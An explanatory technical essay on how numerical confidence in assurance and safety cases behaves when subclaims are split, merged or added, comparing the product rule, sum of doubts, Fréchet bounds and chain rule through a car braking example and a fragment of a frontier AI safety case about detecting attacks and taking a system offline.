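# How confidence in an assurance case changes when its subclaims are added, split or merged

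## Assurance cases, confidence, and what it means to restructure an argument

An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a "safety case". The practice is common in nuclear power, rail, aviation, defence and medicine. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, quotes a standard definition. Under it, a case contains one or more claims about the system, a body of evidence and any assumptions, arguments that link the evidence and assumptions to the claims, and a justification for the choice of top-level claim and method of reasoning.

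An assurance case includes an explicit argument. In older practice, standards mostly listed the evidence a developer had to produce. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical code but offer no explicit rationale for them. An assurance case has to supply that rationale. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces safety cases that include an argument to the 1970s. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument as a hierarchy, with one claim at the top, supporting claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

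Once an argument has that shape, assessors can put numbers on it. They state how confident they are in the claims at the bottom, and a calculation called propagation uses those figures to work out the confidence in the top claim. But people can draw the same argument in many ways. Given identical test reports, one engineer might break a claim into three statements and another into thirty. If the top figure depends on that choice, it reflects how the argument was drawn as well as the evidence. The problem is worse for large arguments. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that typical arguments are large, so small doubts about many bottom-level claims can together become a significant doubt.

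### A braking system with two hazards

Take an electronic braking system for a car. Its designers have found two hazards. In one, the driver presses the pedal and the brakes do not act (loss of braking). In the other, the brakes act when nobody has pressed anything (unwanted braking). A very small safety case for this system has four statements:

- T: The braking system is acceptably safe on public roads.
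- H1: The design adequately controls loss of braking.
- H2: The design adequately controls unwanted braking.
- W: The system has no other hazards, and controlling each of these two is enough to control them when they occur together.

T is the parent claim, and H1 and H2 are its subclaims. W is a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step from the subclaims to the parent is sound. Without W, the subclaims don't establish T, since brakes that always act when commanded and never act otherwise might still overheat on a long descent.

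The part of W about combinations matters because hazards can occur together. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that an argument over two hazards needs three parts: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. In a car, both together could mean that the front brakes lock while the rear brakes do nothing.

Evidence supports the subclaims. For H1, suppose the developers have a fault tree (an analysis of how component failures could combine to cause the hazard) and a set of track tests. For H2, they have tests of the control software on a rig. The leaves of the argument are the claims and assumptions at the bottom, which an assessor has to judge directly.

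The fault tree and the track tests are separate legs if the developers offer each as enough to support H1 on its own. An assessor who distrusted the track tests could then still believe H1 because of the fault tree. H1 and H2 are not separate legs, because T requires both. The two arrangements can look identical in a diagram.

Suppose an assessor has confidence of 0.95 in H1, 0.90 in H2 and 0.98 in W. These figures are invented, and we treat all three statements as leaves for simplicity.

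### Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a set of shapes and arrows for drawing arguments of this kind. Its reference text is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the inference between a goal and the goals that support it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context elements give the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. In the braking case, T, H1 and H2 become goals, "argument over all hazards" is the strategy, the fault tree report is a solution, and "public roads" is context. W would usually be attached to the strategy as an assumption.

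If the supporting goals in a GSN diagram are true, that is sufficient to establish the parent goal. SCSC leaves readers to judge how far to believe the supporting goals, and warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. An optional extension lets an author mark a link in the diagram and attach a separate argument for having confidence in it, but does not include a way to calculate that confidence.

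GSN fixes the structure of an argument but gives no rule for calculating confidence in it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) lists what users of the notation must therefore settle by expert judgment, including how to combine supports that may depend on one another and whether a parent goal needs all of its supporting goals or any one of them. The 2021 SCSC standard leaves this last point less open than the paper suggests, because it requires both lines of argument when two strategies support one goal. In practice, though, people draw alternative lines of argument under a single goal, and the paper's own example diagram mixes "all of these" with "any of these". Two people can therefore agree on every box in a GSN diagram and still calculate different confidence in its top goal without breaking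 any rule of the notation.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the London firm Adelard. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that an assessor can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Rushby considers CAE and GSN similar. They use different shapes and point their arrows in different directions, but the more substantial difference is that CAE emphasizes the written justification for each step, while GSN emphasizes the overall structure. He notes that neither kind of argument has to be a tree, since one item of evidence can support several steps. For example, one rig test might bear on both H1 and H2, and an author could draw it once with two arrows or copy it into both branches.

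Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, examined the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps for CAE. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, then made these blocks the basis of Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the approach. A decomposition block divides a claim over some list, such as hazards, components or periods of time. Concretion makes a vague claim precise. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example a model of the software with the software itself. Calculation derives one quantity from others, and evidence incorporation connects the argument to the evidence. A later addition, the exact defeater, states the negation of a claim so that the authors can try to refute it. (A defeater in general is any specific reason to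 doubt a claim, an item of evidence or an argument step.)

Evidence enters an Assurance 2.0 argument in two stages. A measured claim states what the evidence is, for example that the rig tests ran and exercised a given share of the code. A useful claim states what the evidence means for the case, such as that no path through the software can apply the brakes without a command. The inference from the measured claim to the useful one can fail in many ways, so the confidence passed up the argument is the probability of the useful claim given the measured one.

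Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true, the parent must be true. Many real steps are only inductive: the subclaims strongly suggest the parent but don't guarantee it. Sideclaims are the main tool for making such steps deductive. Unlike a GSN assumption, which by definition has no support, a sideclaim can have its own argument and evidence; for W, this would be a record of a competent hazard analysis. Logically, though, a sideclaim is just another premise. Bloomfield and Rushby call the distinction between sideclaims and subclaims methodological, and they keep it because sideclaims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

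| General term | In GSN | In CAE and Assurance 2.0 | In the braking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | T, H1, H2 |
| Argument step | Strategy | Argument, or block | Division over hazards |
| Sideclaim | Usually an assumption on the strategy | Sideclaim | W |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Fault tree, track tests, rig tests |

### Confidence, and probabilities inside claims

Confidence in a claim is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the assessor judges the claim to be true. Doubt is one minus confidence. A confidence of 0.9 that a braking design is acceptably safe describes the assessor's belief after reading the evidence. It is not a frequency, because there is only one design and it either is acceptably safe or is not.

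Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the scenarios consistent with what the assessor knows, each with a probability. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which the claim is true. Confidence therefore depends on what a claim means, so two claims that are true in exactly the same scenarios must receive the same confidence, however they are worded or arranged on the page.

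Some claims already contain a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, give the example of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000, where pfd is the chance that a system fails when next called on to act. For the car, this would be the claim that the brakes fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 presses of the pedal. An assessor might hold that claim with confidence 0.9, which measures how strongly the assessor believes the failure rate is that low.

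A long run of fault-free presses on a test rig should raise confidence above 0.9 without changing the claim. Tightening the claim to 1 in 100,000 with no new evidence cannot raise confidence in it and will normally lower it, since every system that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability inside the claim internal and confidence in the claim external.

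Failure rates and confidence also follow different rules. An engineer who works out the failure rate of a two-circuit brake from the failure rates of its circuits is using reliability theory, as a step within the argument. Working out confidence in T from confidence in H1, H2 and W is a calculation about belief, made from outside the argument. Of the two, only the confidence calculation might depend on how somebody drew the diagram.

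### A true claim and a sound argument for it

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. SCSC notes that a case can be valid but not yet sound because some of its claims still lack evidence.

The probability that T is true differs from the probability that this argument for T is sound. Suppose the designers overlooked overheating on long descents, but the brake discs happen to be big enough to shed the heat. Then W is false and the argument is unsound, but the brakes are safe and T is true. The assessment rules in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reflect this distinction. Under these rules, a false premise leaves the parent claim unsupported, but concluding that the parent is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

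A short formula connects the two probabilities. Let *s* be the probability that all the premises hold, and let *q* be the probability that T is true if at least one of them fails. When the step is deductive,

P(T) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

With the assessor's figures, *s* lies between 0.83 and 0.90. It cannot exceed 0.90, the probability of H2 alone. It is lowest when the three doubts (0.05, 0.10 and 0.02) never overlap and so add up to 0.17. If *s* is 0.85 and *q* is 0.6, confidence in T is 0.94.

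The gap can be much wider. If an argument has forty independent premises, each with a confidence of 0.98, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.45. Suppose most of them concern matters like the calibration records of a test rig, where an error would rarely mean unsafe brakes, and the same design has already run for years in other cars. The assessor might then reasonably set *q* at 0.9. Confidence in T is again about 0.94, even though the argument more likely than not contains a false premise.

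A calculation that only combines confidence in the premises gives *s*, or a bound on it, and leaves out *q*. For a deductive argument, the result is therefore a lower bound on confidence in the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to have moved towards this reading. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, they wrote that the parent's confidence equals the product of the premises' confidences. In their 2025 report, the same formula has "at least" instead of "equals". The change matters because *s* depends on how much the author wrote down. Adding a premise the argument never needed can lower *s* but cannot raise it, even though the brakes and the evidence about them haven't changed.

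The part that such calculations omit has a practical use. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing an International Atomic Energy Agency publication, describe "chain of confidence" reasoning. Overall risk is the risk if the argument is correct, times the probability that it is correct, plus the risk without the argument, times the probability that it is wrong. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure of an argument that, if correct, puts the chance of a serious brake failure at one in a million. Without the argument, the assessor would have guessed one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

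### Splitting, merging and adding

A split replaces one subclaim with several that are all true exactly when the original is true. For example, H1 can become H1a, "the design adequately controls loss of braking from hydraulic faults", and H1b, "the design adequately controls loss of braking from every other cause".

A merge is the reverse operation. An author could replace H1 and H2 with the single statement that the design adequately controls both loss of braking and unwanted braking.

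An addition introduces a subclaim or leg with new content. Examples would be a subclaim about overheating on long descents, or a new leg for H1 made up of service records from a fleet of cars with the same brakes.

Many changes that look like splits are partly additions. If H1b were worded "from electronic faults" instead of "from every other cause", the two new subclaims would be equivalent to H1 only if every loss of braking were either hydraulic or electronic. A broken pedal linkage is neither. The split would then need its own sideclaim, which would carry some doubt, so an assessor may have good reason to be less confident in the argument after the change.

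When a claim is split, each part is at least as probable as the whole. If H1 is split into H1a and H1b, then H1a is true in every scenario where both are true, so it cannot be less probable than H1. If confidence in H1 is 0.95, confidence in H1a and in H1b must each be at least 0.95, and confidence that both are true must be exactly 0.95.

People do not reliably respect this. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a well-known experiment in which subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more charitable explanation, that people in such tests weigh how well the evidence supports each statement, even when asked about probability. Under either explanation, the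 figure a safety assessor gives for H1a may not be a probability consistent with the 0.95 for H1.

### The invariance test

The invariance test requires confidence to stay the same when the argument is divided differently but the system and the evidence are unchanged. Anyone who treats confidence as a probability must accept this requirement, because H1 is true in the same scenarios as H1a and H1b together. The test also assumes that the assessor knows the same things before and after the change.

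The simplest case is renaming one hazard as two. Suppose someone lists "loss of braking" and "brakes do not respond to the pedal" as separate hazards, with a subclaim for each and confidence 0.95 in both. The car has not changed, so confidence in T should not change. But multiplying the confidences of the hazard subclaims gives 0.855 before the renaming and 0.812 after it. Averaging them instead raises the result from 0.925 to 0.933, because the better-controlled hazard now counts twice. For the same reason, confidence in T should not depend on whether an author draws a shared rig test once or twice, or puts the completeness of the hazard list under sideclaims or subclaims.

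New evidence should change confidence. A failed rig test should lower confidence in H2 and therefore in T. Two years of clean fleet records should raise confidence in H1, though perhaps not by much if the track tests were already convincing.

A newly noticed assumption should change an assessor's confidence only if they had not already allowed for it. Suppose a reviewer realises that every track test took place with a fully charged battery. If the assessor had not thought of this, the evidence for H1 is weaker than it looked, and they should lower the 0.95. If they had already allowed for weak batteries, adding a box labelled "battery fully charged" should not change their confidence. The edit to the diagram is the same in both cases, and the diagram does not record what the assessor already knew.

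A good method must do more than pass the invariance test, since a rule that returned 0.9 for every argument would pass. The confidence it produces must also change when it should, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found a method in which near-total disbelief in the hazard list barely lowered confidence in safety.

Passing is also hard. Suppose an assessor gives H1a and H1b 0.95 each. If exactly the same scenarios would make both claims false, the probability that both are true is 0.95. If no scenario makes both false, it is 0.90. A rule that uses only the two separate figures must give the same answer in both cases, so any precise value it gives is wrong in at least one of them. The alternatives are to ask the assessor how the two claims are related, or to accept a bound, which stays true after a split but may become less informative.

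One objection is that real restructuring always changes the figures at the leaves. Bloomfield and Rushby raised a version of this objection when discussing their own earlier methods, which either multiplied confidences or added up doubts. They observed that under both methods the shape of the argument does not affect the result as long as the leaves keep their values, and that removing a whole branch and its evidence raises confidence at the top. They called these results counterintuitive, but replied that the leaves would have to support different claims after such a change, so assessors would revise the figures, and that human judgment could override the calculation where necessary.

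The reply is partly right, since anyone who splits H1 has to supply two new numbers and may discover a hazard that nobody had considered. But it relies entirely on the assessors to make their figures for H1a and H1b consistent with the old figure for H1 and with the dependence between the two parts. The calculation does not check that they have done so.

Treating the numbers as purely relative does not help much either, because the way an argument is divided can distort comparisons most of all. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the absolute values carry little significance and that their purpose is to compare arguments, or parts of one argument, and Barrett and colleagues repeat the caution. But if one case has ten leaves and another case for the same brakes has sixty, some of the difference between their scores may come only from how finely each author divided the argument.

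## Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

With confidences of 0.95 in H1, 0.90 in H2 and 0.98 in W, the probability that all three premises of the braking argument hold is between 0.83 and 0.90. Someone deciding whether to sell the car may want a single number, which either of two rules can give. The product rule multiplies the confidences, and the sum of doubts adds the doubts and subtracts the total from one. Bloomfield and Rushby offered both rules for Assurance 2.0 arguments in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) and kept both in the May 2024 revision.

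### Deriving the two rules

The chain rule of probability holds for any two claims:

P(H1 and H2) = P(H1) × P(H2 | H1).

Here P(H2 | H1) is the confidence an assessor would have in H2 after learning that H1 is true. A third claim adds a third factor, P(W | H1 and H2), and so on for longer lists. Claims are independent if learning that some of them are true would not change anyone's confidence in the others. Each conditional confidence then equals the unconditional one, and the chain rule becomes the product rule. For the brakes, the product rule gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838.

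The sum of doubts starts from the ways in which the premises can fail. For two claims,

P(H1 false or H2 false) = P(H1 false) + P(H2 false) − P(both false).

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out never understates the doubt. Treating W the same way gives the maximum doubt of 0.17 found earlier, and so a confidence of at least 0.83. Mathematicians call this limit the union bound, and it holds however the claims depend on one another.

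The two results are close because the doubts are small. If *n* claims each carry a doubt *d*, the product rule gives (1 − *d*)ⁿ, which multiplies out to 1 − *nd* plus smaller terms. In Bloomfield and Rushby's tabulated examples, both rules give 0.94 for five subclaims and a sideclaim all at 0.99. With all six at 0.90, the product is 0.53, while adding the doubts gives a confidence of 0.40. In a well-supported argument, the number of claims therefore matters much more than the choice between the two rules.

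### Regrouping the leaves and counting them

Most arguments have several levels, and an assessor applies the chosen rule at each one. Suppose the author of the braking case inserts a new claim between T and the hazards, "the design adequately controls all known hazards", with H1 and H2 beneath it. The product rule gives this new claim 0.855, and multiplying by W gives 0.838, as before. The confidence from adding doubts also stays at 0.83, because the order of addition doesn't affect the total.

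This holds for a tree of any size. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the product rule multiplies all the leaf confidences to get the confidence in the top claim, and that the sum of doubts adds all the leaf doubts. Moving a leaf from the subclaims to the sideclaims doesn't change either result. Both rules therefore pass this part of the invariance test.

A leaf that supports two claims is a partial exception, because its doubt is counted twice. Suppose H1 and H2 both rely on the assumption that the test rig behaves like the real car, and the assessor's confidence in that assumption is 0.95. The assessor carries the doubt of 0.05 into both H1 and H2, so the product at the top includes 0.95 twice, contributing 0.9025, as if there were two unrelated assumptions. Drawing the assumption once with two arrows doesn't help, because the calculation still counts it once for each arrow.

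The larger trouble comes from the sheer number of leaves. Bloomfield and Rushby take a block with three subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 0.99, and then support each of those four claims with another such block, and so on down. The table shows how confidence in the top claim falls as the argument grows. (Their own figures for the two largest arguments are slightly lower under the product rule, because they round at each level.)

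| Levels of blocks | Leaves, each at 0.99 | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.08 | 0 |

This matters in practice because Bloomfield and Rushby want to feed confidence in the top claim into a statistical method for predicting failures, which isn't much use unless that confidence is above 0.9. If every leaf has a confidence of 0.99, the product falls below 0.9 at the eleventh leaf. Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, can also colour each claim red, amber or green according to its calculated confidence. An author could turn a claim from green to red by dividing the argument more finely, without changing the system or the evidence.

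### One claim split into ten

Consider only H1, the claim that the design adequately controls loss of braking, and suppose the assessor's confidence in it is 0.95. The author now splits H1 into ten claims, one for each speed band, and the bands together cover every speed the car can reach. H1 is true exactly when all ten claims are true, so the split adds no content.

If the assessor writes 0.95 for every band, multiplying the confidences gives an overall confidence of 0.599, and adding the doubts gives 0.50. If the assessor writes 0.995, both rules give about 0.95, which matches the original figure. This match doesn't by itself show that 0.995 was the correct entry, or that an assessor who wrote 0.95 forgot to adjust for the smaller claims.

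But an assessor can coherently assign 0.95 to every band. Suppose all the evidence about loss of braking comes from one hydraulic model, and the assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that would invalidate the results at every speed. Each band then deserves 0.95. All ten are true whenever the model is right, so the probability that all ten are true is also 0.95. The product rule gives about 0.60, which is 0.35 too low, because it treats one doubt as ten separate doubts. Adding the doubts gives 0.50, which is still a correct lower bound but is far below the assessor's actual confidence.

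The figure of 0.995 fits a different situation, in which every scenario that makes H1 false affects just one speed band. The original doubt of 0.05 then divides into ten pieces of 0.005. If the bands are independent, each needs a confidence of about 0.9949. So an assessor's doubts about the ten bands can add up to anything from 0.05 to 0.50 and still express the same belief in H1. Neither rule accounts for which situation applies.

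Most real arguments are probably in the middle. For example, there might be a 4 per cent chance that the model is wrong at every speed and, if it isn't, a separate 1 per cent chance of a problem in each band. Confidence in each band is again about 0.95. The probability that all ten are true is 0.87, and that should be the assessor's confidence in H1. Multiplying the ten entries still gives about 0.60.

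### The Fréchet bounds

The Fréchet bounds set out how much the separate figures can establish by themselves. For claims with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the probability that all of them are true is at least

max(0, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

and at most the smallest of the confidences. The lower bound is the sum of doubts in another form, with a floor at zero. The upper bound reflects the fact that an argument which needs every claim cannot be more secure than its weakest one. With every part at 0.95, the interval widens quickly:

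| Parts, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible | Product rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Each end of every interval is possible under some pattern of dependence between the parts, so no calculation from the same separate figures could narrow it. As long as the assessor's figures for the parts are coherent with the figure for the whole, the interval will contain the original 0.95, but by twenty parts it is too wide to be much use.

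The true confidence lies above the product whenever the claims tend to fail together, and claims in a safety case often share causes of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the sum of doubts and the product, but this range can be too low. For ten parts at 0.95, it runs from 0.50 to 0.60, which leaves out both the 0.95 and the 0.87 worked out above. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give an example of claims that could fail together. A developer might show that software tasks cannot interfere with each other by separating them in time and in memory. Separation in time and separation in memory are logically different claims, but one operating system kernel may enforce both, and a faulty kernel could defeat both.

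The product is not a guaranteed lower bound either. If at most one of the ten band subclaims can be false, all ten are true with probability 0.50, and the product overstates this by 0.10. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby revised the formula by replacing "equals" with "at least". The revised formula therefore holds if the subclaims are independent or tend to fail together, but it can be false if their failures tend to exclude one another.

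### Asking for conditional confidence

The full chain rule avoids all of this because it is exact. For the ten speed bands that depend on one hydraulic model, the assessor puts 0.95 on the first. If the first band is fine, then the model is right, so the other nine each get 1 and the product is 0.95. If the doubts never overlap, the assessor puts 0.995 on the first band, 0.990/0.995 on the second, 0.985/0.990 on the third, and so on, with the figures falling very slightly. Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, so the product is again 0.95.

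The chain rule therefore passes the invariance test however finely the author divides the claim. It also avoids counting doubt about the shared test rig twice. Once the assessor has supposed that the rig behaves like the car, that assumption has a confidence of 1 when it appears again, which leaves the product unchanged.

The assessor still supplies ten numbers, but the questions are harder. The seventh is now "how confident are you in the seventh band, supposing the first six are fine?" rather than "how confident are you in the seventh band?" The assessor can check the answers by working through the list backwards, since the order of the bands should not change the result. A different result means the answers are inconsistent.

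In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby once argued that assessors give conditional figures without being asked to. They reasoned that every claim in a sound argument has to be true, so an assessor judging a subclaim implicitly assumes that the sideclaim holds. They could then treat the assessor's number as "really" conditional and justify the product rule without assuming independence.

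This works only if the assessor takes the claims in some order and assumes only the earlier ones. The same reasoning would apply equally well to the sideclaim or any other claim in the argument, and the assessor would then judge each one assuming that all the others were true. For the ten speed bands, this gives every band a confidence of 1. The product is also 1, so the 5 per cent doubt about the hydraulic model is lost.

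### Seven figures from an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of an AI safety case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025). The case is an inability argument, which tries to show that an AI system lacks the capability to cause a certain harm, here by assisting cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline.

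Three subclaims support the seven-day limit: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, a revision procedure ensures that staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false. A sideclaim is that these activities follow one another without delay. Each subclaim rests on an item of evidence that has its own sideclaim, for example that a test of the emergency shutdown was representative of real conditions. The assessor must supply seven figures in total.

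Barrett and colleagues assumed values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three subclaims given their evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby, discussing the example later, give the confidence in each branch as 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, which implies 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for the sideclaims on the evidence. Barrett and colleagues obtained about 0.2 from the product rule. Under the sum of doubts, the doubts from those six figures alone total 1.3, before including any doubt about the sideclaim on delays. The calculated confidence is therefore negative, and Barrett and colleagues rounded it up to 0.

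These inputs are illustrative, so the results show how the arithmetic works but aren't evidence about what any AI model can or cannot do. The calculation also covers only a fragment of a template, not a finished case for a deployed system.

Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that doubt in the parent claim equals the sum of the separate doubts when those doubts are independent, and they list independence among the method's assumptions. Two independent doubts of 0.05 give a combined doubt of 0.0975, because both claims could be false. The sum, 0.10, is exact only if the two claims can't both be false. Barrett and colleagues also object that the subclaims aren't independent, because the same budget, staff and research may support all three activities. That is a good objection to the product rule. Under the sum of doubts, shared causes make the result more pessimistic than it needs to be,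 but it is still a valid lower bound on confidence in the parent.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated what seven equal figures would give 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. Each has to be about 99.3 per cent under either rule. They think this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims in the fragment. They also note that the full safety case is much larger and that even 95 per cent might be too low where the potential harm is severe.

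The 99.3 per cent depends almost entirely on the number of figures the assessor must supply, because it is close to one minus 0.05/7. Merging each item of evidence with its sideclaim, so that an assessor judged "the shutdown test succeeded and was representative" as one statement, would reduce the seven figures to four and the requirement to about 98.7 per cent. With seventy figures, the requirement would rise above 99.9 per cent. A regulator who demanded 99 per cent confidence in every leaf would therefore set a different standard for the same argument depending on how it was drawn.

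### Thorough arguments and low scores

Adding any uncertain claim lowers the score under both rules. Barrett and colleagues observe that a safety case with more claims tends to end up with less confidence, even though it may just be more thorough.

The template they worked from includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the template for supporting this claim directly with evidence and leaving out the argument that should connect them. Barrett and colleagues had already written an expanded version for their own purposes, and the seven-day limit is one branch of it. An assessor gives the claim one figure when it is a leaf, but needs seven for that branch alone in the expanded version. A developer who follows the advice of Feakins and colleagues and writes out the missing reasoning can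 therefore expect a lower score than one who leaves the claim bare, unless the assessor raises the individual figures a good deal.

Sometimes the lower score is right. In the braking case, the product rule gives 0.855 without W and 0.838 with it. The 0.855 was never a proper estimate for T because it left out the existing doubt about W. If the longer argument only splits H1 into speed bands, it adds no new doubt, so any drop comes from the rule or from careless figures for the parts. The same is true of adding a premise the argument never needed, such as a second analysis that confirms the first.

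Barrett and colleagues also complain that the rules give every subclaim equal importance. They suggest that detection might matter more than the later steps, because early detection leaves time to try something else. Premises in a strict conjunction are all equally necessary, but they can differ in what happens when they are false. Late removal of the AI system, for example, might be survivable where a failure to detect the attack would not be. The formula P(T) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q* accounts for this through *q*, the probability that the top claim is true even though the argument has failed. Neither rule includes *q*, so neither can reflect this difference.

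### The adjustment factor

Bloomfield and Rushby had already proposed a remedy for the penalty on thoroughness before Barrett and colleagues wrote about it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby allow the assessor to multiply the calculated confidence by a factor *f*:

confidence in parent = *f* × confidence that all the premises are true.

The factor *f* reflects how well the author has justified the step from premises to parent. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from DO-178C, the aircraft software guidelines. For less critical software, a developer can check the code directly against high-level requirements. For more critical software, the developer also writes low-level requirements, checks the code against those, and checks those against the high-level ones. The longer route has more evidence, and therefore more leaves, so the plain rules would give it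 lower confidence. They argue that each of the smaller steps can be much more convincing than the single large one, and that *f* should be higher to reflect this.

Suppose, for illustration, that each check has a confidence of 0.95. Without adjustment, the direct route scores 0.95 and the longer route 0.90, although the longer route is more rigorous and should score higher. If the assessor gives the large step an *f* of 0.85 and each small step 0.98, the direct route scores 0.81 and the longer route 0.87. But if the assessor gives the large step 0.95 instead, the direct route scores 0.90 and ranks first again. The ranking depends on *f*, and the method has no procedure for choosing it.

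It's possible to work out what *f* would have to be. Let *r* be the probability that the parent is true when all the premises are true. Then

*f* = *r* + *q* × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

So *f* combines two judgments: how reliable the step is, and how likely the parent is to be true even if a premise fails. If the step is deductive, *r* is 1 and *f* is at least 1. An *f* of 0.85 therefore means that the premises don't fully establish the parent, and Assurance 2.0 would normally call for another sideclaim. *f* can also be large, and would be about 2.1 for the forty-premise argument in the previous section, where *s* was about 0.45 and *q* was 0.9. Because the correct *f* depends on *s*, an assessor cannot choose one value for a type of argument and keep using it when the evidence changes.

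A factor could also correct the result for the split into ten speed bands. To get from 0.599 back to 0.95, the assessor would need an *f* of about 1.6, or 1.9 with the sum of doubts. Only an assessor who already knew that the answer was 0.95 could pick those values, so the calculation would contribute nothing.

Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and worry that they make assessments harder to reproduce and compare. They suggest constraining the adjustments, requiring a written justification for each, or following a more explicit procedure. A written justification would help most if it separated *r* from *q*, since a reviewer could then challenge each on its own evidence.

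The factor remains in the December 2025 report as an optional multiplier that is 1 unless the assessor changes it. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby start with a confidence of 0.8 that tests achieved a certain level of code coverage. They multiply it by 0.95 for the inference from that coverage to the absence of unreachable code, and by 0.9 for the sideclaim, to get 0.684. Here the factor has a single clear purpose, to record *r* for a step that isn't quite deductive.

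### Why Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the rules

Practitioners were already sceptical of numerical methods in general. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive one.

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* saying that they no longer recommended the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. Their December report explains that both rules give very low figures, which fall further with each step up the tree, so confidence in the top claim is always poor. They also complain that the results depend little on the shape of the argument.

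Under the invariance test, it is a merit that the rules give the same result when the leaves are merely regrouped. However, the rules also ignore why a case's author listed several subclaims. Logically, Assurance 2.0 treats every list of subclaims as a conjunction. But the subclaims may cover different circumstances, or they may support the same conclusion in different ways, in which case confidence might reasonably be higher in the parent than in the subclaims. The replacement method, as Bloomfield and Rushby summarise it in the March 2026 version of the report, uses different formulas depending on how independent and diverse the subclaims are and how they remove concerns about the parent.

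Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the old rules suitable for some steps. One is the conditional chain, where subclaims build on each other in sequence and the assessor multiplies conditional confidences, following the chain rule. In their example, three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Adding the doubts gives an overall confidence of 0.55, and multiplying the confidences gives 0.61. They then suppose that confidence in the second subclaim is 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third is 0.95 if the first two are true. The chain gives 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.76. This is well above the product, so it falls outside the range they had expected for reasonable estimates a year and a half earlier.

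Bloomfield and Rushby also read the seven-day claim about the AI system as a conditional chain. The developer can revise the safety case only after detecting an attack, and the system is removed after the revision. In their view, the wording of the subclaims already makes them conditional. The second, for instance, concerns what happens within five days *of detection*. They conclude that the branch figures of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 are the conditional confidences that the chain rule needs. Multiplying these figures gives 0.218, the same as the product rule (leaving aside the sideclaim about delays), but they now regard the answer as exact.

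That conclusion seems too strong because it confuses a condition inside a claim with a condition on the assessor's belief. The revision subclaim is about what staff will do once an attack has been detected. The chain rule requires the confidence the assessor would have in that subclaim after learning that the monitoring catches every new attack within a day. If the same managers and budget support both activities, learning this should also make the assessor more confident in the revision procedure. The wording "within five days of detection" doesn't make the 0.81 account for that increase.

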